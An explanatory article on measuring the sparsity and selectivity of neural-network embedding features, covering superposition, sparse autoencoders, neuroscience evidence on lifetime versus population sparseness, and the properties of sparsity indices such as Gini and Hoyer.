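# Sparsity and selectivity of embedding features: measuring them, learning sparse codes, and testing whether sparse features are interpretable

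## What embedding features, selectivity and sparsity are

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a word, a sentence, an image, or the internal state of a neural network partway through a computation. Language models compute with embeddings, but the individual numbers usually mean nothing to a person who looks at them. One popular remedy is to search for sparse features, which are quantities computed from the embedding that are zero on most inputs. Researchers hope that a feature that responds to only a few inputs does so for a reason a person can state. Whether they are right depends partly on what "selective" means, because researchers use the word in at least three senses and can switch between them when arguing for sparse features.

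### Coordinates and directions

The simplest embeddings come from counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, count how often each word in a Wikipedia corpus occurs near each other word. A small corner of the resulting table looks like this:

| | aardvark | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 0 | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
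| digital | 0 | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 0 | 3325 | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is the embedding of one word, and each column is a coordinate named after a word, so a reader can see why *cherry* scores 442 on the fourth. The full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and is mostly zeros because most words never occur near most others. Word2vec instead trains a classifier to predict which words occur near which, and keeps the classifier's weights as the embeddings. These learned vectors are short and dense, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers per word with few zeros. Jurafsky and Martin write that the dimensions of these vectors "don't have a clear interpretation", but that dense vectors work better than sparse counts on every language-processing task. Returning to counts would therefore give named coordinates but worse performance on those tasks.

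Columns can also be combined. If we give *pie* and *sugar* a weight of 1 and every other column a weight of 0, then add up the weighted values, *cherry* scores 467, *strawberry* 79, *information* 18 and *digital* 9. This set of weights is a direction in the space, and it seems to track something like dessert. A coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A *feature* is a coordinate or direction whose response to inputs can be measured, and its value on one input is its *activation*.

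Which of the two to study depends on how the network uses the embedding. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if you multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read it by the inverse, the model behaves exactly as before but the embedding's coordinates are completely different. The paper describes such an embedding as having no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its individual axes to be special. The axes are special when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and the paper reserves the word "neuron" for this case. Training may then push the network to line its concepts up with the axes, though often it doesn't.

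Rotating the axes of an embedding space can change how sparse the embeddings are. Two inputs with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one active coordinate each, but if the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the embeddings become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with two active coordinates each. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose that if a change of parameters alters a quantity but leaves the model's function intact, the quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the model. By that rule, the sparsity of a word2vec coordinate is not a property of the model, because it depends on the choice of axes. The activations of a direction avoid this problem, because they stay the same when its weights are transformed to match the embedding.

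Yao and colleagues also distinguish between using a direction to read an embedding and using one to build it. To read an embedding, we multiply its entries by the matching entries of the direction and add up the products, which gives an activation. To build an embedding, we add some amount of the direction to it. The two kinds of direction are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild embeddings from a few active units, have weights for each use.

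### Three meanings of "selective"

A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name, such as "about law" or "written in French". Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, which is a generous test. Elhage and colleagues, like many in the field, use "feature" for the property itself. Keeping the two words separate allows for features that match no concept.

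Suppose that four features of some text embedding have these activations on eight documents (the numbers are invented):

| Document | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French contract | 0 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| French recipe | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| French weather report | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| French match report | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| English contract | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| English recipe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| English weather report | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
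| English match report | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Features A and D are selective in the sense of *narrowness*, meaning that each responds to few inputs, here two out of eight. Neuroscientists often use "selectivity" in this sense. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) describes the sparseness of one neuron's responses over many stimuli as "sometimes called stimulus selectivity". *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* also measures selectivity by how concentrated a neuron's responses are, and treats which stimulus the neuron prefers as a separate question.

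*Class preference* is a stronger response to one labelled class than to others. Feature C averages 8 on contracts and 4 on everything else, so it prefers contracts, even though it is active on every document. Researchers who work on image networks tend to use "selectivity" in this sense. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) derives a class selectivity index from the labels of the images that activate a neuron most. Standards differ a good deal even within this sense. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compares measures based on class averages with a much stricter one, which requires every member of the class to produce a higher activation than every non-member. Feature C passes a test based on class averages but fails the stricter one, because the French match report activates it more than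 the English contract does.

The third sense is *coherence*, meaning that everything the feature responds to shares one concept. Features B and D are coherent. B is active on half of the documents, so few people would call it sparse, but "written in French" describes it perfectly. A responds to a French recipe and an English match report, which share no concept that anyone would name unprompted.

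### From sparse to selective to interpretable

The argument for sparse features has two steps. First, a feature that is active on few inputs is selective. Second, a selective feature is interpretable, meaning that someone could predict when it will be active from a short description. *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) states the first step cautiously, saying that sparsity appears to encourage selective responses, so the two "seem closely related".

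The first step is true almost by definition if "selective" means narrow, because narrowness is sparsity over inputs. It makes a further claim if "selective" means preference or coherence, but a sparsity score can't support that claim. For example, features A and D have the same eight activations in a different order. Any sparsity index computed from the activations alone gives them the same score, because it ignores which document produced which activation, and that is the only difference between A and D.

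Narrow responses are also easy to produce. Any direction, however meaningless, will be sparse if it counts as active only above a high enough threshold. Sharp tuning can arise even without anyone setting a threshold. *Mean-Field Analysis of Orientation Selectivity in Inhibition-Dominated Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) describes how a randomly wired network, with no structure specific to any feature, can produce it by weakening the part of its input that all stimuli share and amplifying the part that varies.

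How selective a feature appears also depends on which inputs were tested. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) gives the example of a well-known human neuron that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw only about a hundred images, and others might have activated the neuron too. Researchers can test an artificial network on far more inputs, but they still have to decide which collection is reasonable, and a feature that rarely activates on news articles may activate often on computer code.

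The second step fails for A, which is narrow but has no short description. It also works poorly for C, because "contracts" is a poor guide to when C is active. The step is plausible only for coherent features. So anyone who accepts the first step because sparse features are narrow, and the second because coherent features are easy to describe, is using "selective" in two different senses.

Even with coherence, people may have no word for the shared property. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as human-understandable properties partly because AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that chemists don't yet recognise. Several descriptions may also fit equally well. Freiesleben imagines a set of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so those images can't show whether a response is to basketballs or to orange.

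For Freiesleben, part of a model represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing or manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. This is stricter than interpretability as defined above, and it seems best to keep the two separate, since a feature could be easy to describe and still make no difference to what the network does.

### Concepts as directions, and superposition

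A *monosemantic* feature responds to one concept. A *polysemantic* feature responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron might be active for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) emphasises "unrelated" in its definition, but whether concepts are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. A feature active on contracts and court rulings is polysemantic if we treat those as two separate concepts, but monosemantic if we treat them both as "law".

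The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons begins with the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks represent concepts as directions. If concept $i$ is present in an input with strength $x_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the embedding is $h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots$ The strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input; only the step from strengths to embedding has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues support the hypothesis mainly by arguing that later layers can easily use concepts stored as directions. Networks do most of their computation with linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept that has its own direction in a single step, whereas other formats would take more layers to decode.

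Researchers still dispute how much of this is true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept that a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. Lee and colleagues question whether the weak form should be called a hypothesis, because it is so hard to refute. A search for sparse directions can succeed under the weak form, but it will miss or break up any concepts that the network represents in other ways.

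Now suppose that a network has more concepts to represent than its embedding has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. *Superposition* is the storage of more concepts than dimensions as overlapping directions of this kind. It comes at the price of interference. With directions of length 1, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets it out, reading concept $i$ from the embedding gives

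$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \cos\theta_{ij} ,$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between directions $i$ and $j$. The reading is the true strength plus some share of every other active concept.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding represents five concepts, with their directions spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart. When only concept 1 is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and the readings for the other two are −0.81. Any threshold between 0.31 and 1 therefore identifies the active concept. When concepts 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along direction 2 with length 0.62, so the embedding is identical to one in which only concept 2 is active, at strength 0.62. Superposition is therefore workable when concepts are rarely active together.

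Superposition makes some neurons in a layer polysemantic, because the layer has fewer neurons than concepts to represent. But superposition and polysemantic neurons can each occur without the other. A word embedding can hold concepts in superposition even though it has no neurons in the strict sense. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights make concepts share a neuron, even when neurons outnumber concepts.

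Superposition gives a good reason to look for sparse features, because if a network's concepts are sparse directions, searching for sparse directions is a sensible way to find them. Zhao adds a geometric reason. If two coordinates are always active together, rotating their axes lets them reconstruct the data equally well, so neither axis has to mean anything. But when inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations make the representation less sparse, so sparsity picks out one set of axes.

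But this argument goes from concepts to sparsity, which is the reverse of the two-step inference. Even if every concept were a sparse direction, many sparse directions might not be concepts. Zhao therefore treats the features that a sparse autoencoder finds as proposals, whose meaning and effect on the network's behaviour still need to be tested.

### Where the idea came from

The idea began in neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that the relays between sense organs and brain strip out redundancy so that fewer nerve impulses carry the same information. Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, restated the principle in terms of neurons, saying that the stimulus is represented as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy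 reduction revisited*, thought that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned the principle into a learning procedure for natural images and used it to account for the response properties of cells in the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, extended the work to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which superposition also requires. In the 2010s, computational linguists used the method to turn dense word vectors into sparse ones with readable coordinates. Sparse autoencoders apply the same approach to the internal activations of neural networks.

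Barlow's economy was about how many neurons are active for one stimulus, whereas the inference from sparse to selective starts from how many inputs activate one neuron. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* calls the first quantity sparseness and the second selectivity.

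## Sparse across inputs or sparse across features

We can compute both quantities from one table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, like the table of eight documents above. *Lifetime sparseness* measures how strongly a column's activations are concentrated on a few inputs, and *population sparseness* measures how strongly a row's activations are concentrated on a few features. The names come from neuroscience, where the columns are neurons, the rows are stimuli, and "selectivity" often means lifetime sparseness.

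Two counts are enough if we only consider whether a feature is active. The *density* of a feature is the fraction of inputs on which it is active, and the *L0* of an input is the number of features active on it. In the eight-document table, the English recipe has an L0 of 1, but its one active feature, C, has a density of 100%. We have to read C's density from its column, because the recipe's row only shows which features are active on that document.

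### Three small tables

Suppose there are four inputs and four features, and write 1 for active and 0 for inactive. In the *one-to-one* table, each feature is active on its own input:

| One-to-one | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Density | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

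This table is sparse both ways. In the *always-on* table, every input activates F1 and nothing else:

| Always-on | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Density | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

The rows are exactly as sparse as before, yet the only feature that does anything is completely unselective. In the *all-at-once* table, input 1 activates everything:

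| All-at-once | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Density | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

Now every feature is as narrow as in the one-to-one table, but the code for input 1 is as dense as possible. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, use the same kind of case, a set of perfectly correlated units, to show that penalizing each unit's own activity isn't enough to make a code sparse. They suggest also requiring that the inputs can be reconstructed from the code. This requirement would rule out both bad tables, since the always-on table gives all four inputs the same code and the all-at-once table gives three of them the same code. It wouldn't rule out a table with one always-on feature and plenty of useful ones.

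### Why the averages always agree

The mean density is 25% in all three tables, and the mean L0 is 1, which is 25% of four features. This is not a coincidence. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if feature $j$ is active on input $i$ and 0 otherwise, with $N$ inputs and $M$ features. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} a_{ij}\Big) \;=\; \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\Big).$$

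The left side is the mean density and the right side is the mean L0 divided by the number of features. Both equal the fraction of active cells in the table, because the total is the same whether we add up the columns or the rows first. In the eight-document table, 16 of the 32 cells are active, so the mean density is 50% and the mean L0 is 2 out of 4 features.

The averages don't measure how the activity is spread out. In the randomly wired network simulated in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, all stimuli produced about the same population sparseness, but selectivity varied a lot across the excitatory neurons, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

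Limiting how many features can be active at once does not guarantee that each feature is selective. A TopK sparse autoencoder, for example, keeps only the largest few activations for each input. With 16,000 features and at most 32 active per input, the mean density is at most 0.2%, but the same 32 features could be active on every input while the other 15,968 never fire. Even a single feature that was always on couldn't be detected from the mean, because the rest could still average 0.19%.

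A cap on L0 limits how many features can be active on a large share of inputs. The densities of all the features add up to the mean L0, so with a mean L0 of 32, at most 64 features can be active on half of the inputs or more. When there are thousands of features, most of them must therefore be narrow. But the cap doesn't determine which ones are narrow, and features that never fire count as narrow too. A limit on each feature's density doesn't limit how many features are active on a single input, since 16,000 features that are each active on 1% of inputs could all be active on the same 1%.

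Milder versions of these patterns appear in trained networks. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) examines a language model whose hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative. During training, layer 0 ended up using a much smaller set of hidden units, but the number active on each token (a word or piece of a word) did not fall by as much, so each unit in use was active on many tokens. The unit at the 65th percentile was active on at least 31% of the tokens in a sequence, compared with 3.2% in layer 2, the next highest. Layers 4 and 5 were closer to the one-to-one table. They used around 30,000 units over a batch of text but comparatively few on any one token.

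Density also depends on what counts as an input. A feature active on a random 1% of tokens will be active at least once in about 99% of 500-token documents. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) raises a similar problem for neurons, whose lifetime sparseness changes with the time scale of the measurement.

### Spreading the activity evenly

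One way to close the gap is to require all features to have about the same total activation, a property called "high dispersal". *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) describes a learning algorithm that aims for high dispersal along with population sparsity and lifetime sparsity. Dispersal excludes the always-on table, but it isn't enough without the other two properties, because a table full of ones is perfectly dispersed. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) makes this objection and sets a stricter target, in which each input activates exactly one feature and every feature is active on the same number of inputs. With four inputs and four features, only the one-to-one table and its reorderings meet this target.

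More generally, if every input has an L0 of $K$, the average density of the $M$ features is $K/M$, so if all the features have the same density, each must have a density of $K/M$. But real concepts aren't equally common. A rule that gave "written in French" and "about aardvarks" the same density would force at least one of the features to misrepresent its concept.

The one-to-one table can also tell apart only as many inputs as it has features. Foldiak and Endres compare such a code to a computer keyboard, with one key per character. With 100 features, it can represent 100 inputs, whereas a code with five active features per input has about 75 million possible combinations. But to use those combinations, each feature has to respond to many inputs, and nothing so far requires those inputs to have anything in common. Foldiak and Endres point out that one could pick the combinations at random.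 If we gave every input a random five of the 100 features, each row would have an L0 of 5 and each column a density of about 5%. The table would be sparse across both inputs and features, and the inputs would rarely be confused, but no feature would be coherent.

### Neurons that are sparse in only one way

Neuroscientists have found the same distinction in recordings. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) analysed 145 neurons in awake rats that heard tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds. Experimenters using conventional electrodes find neurons by their firing, so they tend to miss quiet ones. To include these, the team attached glass electrodes to whatever neurons the electrodes touched. At any instant, fewer than 5% of the neurons were firing more than 20 spikes per second above their baseline. Activity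 was this sparse even though the neurons were broadly tuned to frequency, because half of them showed no detectable response to anything in the tests, many responses were brief, and only about a quarter of the detectable increases exceeded the 20-spike mark.

The unresponsive half of the neurons are like F2, F3 and F4 in the always-on table, since they make every row sparser without making any active neuron more selective. Hromádka and colleagues acknowledge that each neuron might respond strongly to some sound they didn't play. If so, the neuron's column would look narrow over a larger collection of sounds.

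Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) made the largest direct comparison in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*. They recorded the responses to 806 photographs of objects from 674 neurons in two monkeys, in a brain area involved in recognising objects. They calculated the kurtosis of every column (one neuron's responses to all the photographs) and every row (all the neurons' responses to one photograph). Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation, and is 0 for a bell curve. The mean was 3.50 for columns and 12.51 for rows, so the rows were considerably sparser.

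Lehky and colleagues worried that this could be an artefact. If 99 neurons always fired at 10 spikes per second and one always fired at 100, the population kurtosis would be about 95, even though no neuron would distinguish between stimuli. Dividing each neuron's responses by its own mean left the gap between population sparseness and single-neuron selectivity in place, but dividing by its standard deviation made population sparseness collapse to below single-neuron selectivity. Removing the most selective 10% of neurons made little difference to population sparseness, whereas removing the 10% whose responses varied over the widest range made it drop sharply. The sparse rows came mainly from differences in scale between neurons, and the most selective neurons contributed little.

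This result also means that, for a measure like kurtosis, statistically independent units must have the same distribution of responses for the two averages to be equal. Foldiak and Endres make the common claim that independence is enough, and Berkes, White and Fiser repeat it in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*. As a counterexample, consider a large population of independent neurons whose responses are normally distributed around the same mean, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation of 10. Each neuron has a kurtosis of 0, but the population has a kurtosis of about 2.9. Berkes and colleagues rescale each neuron's responses before they measure population sparseness, which reduces the problem.

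An earlier study, *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*, used only 20 stimuli and, according to Lehky and colleagues, concluded that the two measures were identical. Small samples tend to miss rare large responses, which could explain much of the disagreement. Lehky and colleagues found that both scores rose as they included more data, and that the population score rose faster. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, simulated up to 10,000 neurons, each responding to a small share of 2,000 stimuli, and usually got sparser rows than columns too. They also found that kurtosis could vary a great deal within a simulation, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

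Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, test whether the sparse rows have different neurons active in them. They measure the average correlation between a population's responses to different stimuli. The always-on table would score 1, and a large one-to-one table would score close to 0. In 15 data sets from monkey cortex, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey, the neurons' average responses to striped patterns had a correlation of 0.987 with their average responses to natural images. Much of the measured population sparseness therefore had little to do with which stimulus the monkey saw. The neurons may still have responded differently to different stimuli, because a high score can arise whenever neurons differ more in their usual firing rates than any one neuron changes from stimulus to stimulus.

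The same problem affects comparisons between models. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that selectivity and population sparseness need to be distinguished. In model codes for natural images, the lifetime kurtosis of the units was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and isn't designed to be sparse, produced the code with the sparsest rows. This is probably because its first few components account for most of the variation in every image, so the same few units dominate every row. In *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst found that Olshausen and Field's sparse code was only somewhat sparser than principal components, and that separating the two clearly required a measure of dispersal.

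### Does the brain maximise sparseness?

Work on sparse codes in the brain has often assumed that neurons with high lifetime sparseness need few spikes, that a lifetime-sparse code is also population-sparse, and that the cortex maximises lifetime sparseness. The first assumption fails for any measure that ignores scale, such as kurtosis, because a neuron could fire ten times as much to everything and keep the same score. The all-at-once table contradicts the second, since its code is lifetime-sparse but not population-sparse. On the third, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites recordings in which lifetime sparseness does not increase from visual area V1 to the later area V4, although we might expect it to if the cortex maximised it. The paper describes the lifetime sparseness of V1 neurons as moderate, with wide variation even between neighbours.

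Berkes and colleagues tested maximisation in two other ways. If the visual cortex learns to be sparse, its responses should become sparser as an animal gains experience. They showed films to 15 ferrets of different ages, from eye opening to adulthood, and found that lifetime and population sparseness both fell with age. Zylberberg and DeWeese reply that this doesn't refute sparse coding. In their own model, and in Olshausen and Field's, sparseness can rise or fall during learning, depending on whether the network starts below or above the level at which it settles.

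For the other test, Berkes and colleagues recorded from three rats, first awake and then under increasing doses of anaesthetic. Anaesthesia disrupts the connections within the cortex that sparse coding models rely on to choose between competing explanations of an image, so sparseness should have dropped, but both kinds rose. Earlier studies that Berkes and colleagues cite found that V1 neurons have much the same preferences for orientation and direction of motion in anaesthetised animals as in awake ones. So lifetime sparseness can apparently increase with little change in what a neuron is selective for.

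## Computing a sparsity index for a feature

Researchers use dozens of formulas for sparsity, which can rank the same features in opposite orders. The five below measure lifetime sparseness when we apply them to one feature's activations over many inputs. We compare them using a hypothetical feature whose activations on ten inputs are (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

### Five indices

The feature is active on three inputs out of ten, so its density is 0.3. Density doesn't depend on the strength of the activations, so it would also be 0.3 if the three active values were 100, 0.1 and 0.1.

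The Treves–Rolls index takes strength into account. For activations $r_1, \dots, r_N$ on $N$ inputs, it is the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Here $a$ is 0.64/2.6, or 0.246. If a feature has the same activation on every input that activates it, $a$ equals its density. Uneven activations make $a$ smaller than the density, so we can think of $a$ as a density that counts weak responses for less. Rolls and Tovee (1995), who studied neurons in the temporal cortex, were interested in sparseness partly because it helps determine how many memories a network can store.

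Since $a$ gets smaller as a feature gets sparser, neuroscientists often turn it round. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, use a version that they attribute to Vinje and Gallant:

$$S = \frac{1 - a}{1 - 1/N}$$

The index is 0 if the feature responds equally to every input and 1 if it responds to only one. For our example, it is 0.754/0.9, or 0.84. The formula does not use information about how the inputs are related, but in mouse visual cortex it agrees well with more specialised measures of tuning. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* reports correlations of about 0.8 with selectivity for the orientation of moving stripes, and of 0.85 to 0.95 with selectivity for natural images.

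The Hoyer index comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, who wanted to control how sparse a learned code was. It uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

In our example, L1 is 8 and L2 is $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.10, which gives 0.74. This index also runs from 0 to 1.

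The Gini index was invented to measure inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, sort the activations from smallest to largest, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$, and define it as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{r_{(k)}}{L_1}\left(\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

Equivalently, $G$ is the average absolute difference between the activations of two inputs drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the mean activation. In the example, the average difference is 1.24 and the mean is 0.8, so $G$ is 0.775, which rounds to 0.78. The highest possible $G$ is $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.9 for ten inputs.

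The last index is the measure of extreme values from the monkey recordings. Its full name is excess kurtosis, because the formula subtracts the 3 that a bell curve would score:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Our example scores 0.41. Lehky and colleagues divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$, both in the average and in the standard deviation, which would reduce the score to 0.07. The difference is negligible for thousands of inputs, but it is a reason not to read much into kurtosis for ten.

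### Why Vinje–Gallant and Hoyer always agree

Write $\rho$ for the ratio $L_1/L_2$. If no activation is negative, the Treves–Rolls index is $\rho^2/N$, so

$$S = \frac{N - \rho^2}{N - 1} = H \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N} + \rho}{\sqrt{N} + 1}$$

$S$ and $H$ depend only on $\rho$ and the number of inputs, and both fall as $\rho$ rises, so they rank features identically when every feature is measured on the same number of inputs. If a paper's results depend only on that ranking, reporting that they hold for both indices adds no evidence beyond reporting it for one.

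The scores themselves differ, and Vinje–Gallant is higher everywhere except at 0 and 1. For features that have a single value whenever they are active, with a large number of inputs, the indices compare as follows:

| Density | Vinje–Gallant | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −2 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 95 |
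| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 995 |

So a Hoyer score of 0.9 describes a much sparser feature than a Vinje–Gallant score of 0.9. The table also shows that rare features all score close to 1 on the bounded indices, while their kurtosis values are more spread out. Hurley and Rickard ran a similar test with random lists of zeros and ones. Their version of kurtosis barely changed until the lists were very sparse, then rose sharply.

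A feature that is active on 99% of inputs also has a kurtosis of 95, because kurtosis measures distance from the mean regardless of direction. Anyone using it to find sparse features should also check density, to exclude features that are nearly always on.

### The choice of zero

Now add 1 to every activation in the original example. The differences between inputs are the same as before, but most of the scores are not:

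| Activations | Density | Vinje–Gallant | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 and seven 0s | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 5, 4, 2 and seven 1s | 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 10 and nine 0.01s | 1 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 5.1 |

The reason is easiest to see if we rewrite the Treves–Rolls index in terms of the mean and standard deviation:

$$1 - a = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}$$

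Adding 1 to every value of the feature raises its mean from 0.8 to 1.8 and leaves its standard deviation at 1.4. This changes the Vinje–Gallant and Hoyer indices, because they measure variation relative to the mean. Kurtosis doesn't change, because it is computed after subtracting the mean.

This matters for embeddings because the zero of an embedding coordinate is often arbitrary. If we add a constant to a coordinate, we can cancel it by adjusting the next layer's constant terms, and the network will compute the same function. By contrast, many sparse autoencoders set negative values to zero, so a hidden unit with value zero is inactive.

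The last row of the table has the opposite problem. The feature is active on every input, so its density is 1, but most of its values are too small for it to be meaningfully dense. The tiny values barely affect the other indices, which are close to their maximum for ten inputs. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer index because it doesn't depend on the scale of the data, but acknowledges that the index arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

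### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Many sparsity indices exist, and Hurley and Rickard propose six criteria that a good one should meet. Four of these come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality. In Hurley and Rickard's analogy, each input is a person and the feature's activation on that input is the person's wealth, so a sparse feature is like a society where a few people own almost everything.

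The table applies each criterion to the activations (0, 1, 3, 5), for which the Gini index is 0.47 and the Hoyer index is 0.48:

| Criterion | What changes | New activations | Sparsity should | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | A rich person gives to a poorer one | 0, 2, 3, 4 | fall | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Scaling | Everyone's wealth doubles | 0, 2, 6, 10 | stay the same | 0.47 | 0.48 |
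| Rising Tide | Everyone receives 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | fall | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Cloning | Everyone gains an identical twin | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | stay the same | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Bill Gates | One person becomes far richer | 0, 1, 3, 20 | rise | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Babies | A person with nothing arrives | 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | rise | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Of the 15 measures that Hurley and Rickard compare, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The random-pair description makes it fairly clear why. Doubling all the activations doubles both the average gap and the mean, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a positive constant raises the mean without changing the gaps, so the ratio falls. Cloning changes neither the average gap nor the mean, because a random pair from the cloned list has the same distribution as before. A Robin Hood transfer narrows the gap between the two activations involved, doesn't increase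 their average gap to any other activation, and leaves the mean unchanged. Theaditional two criteria follow because Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies.

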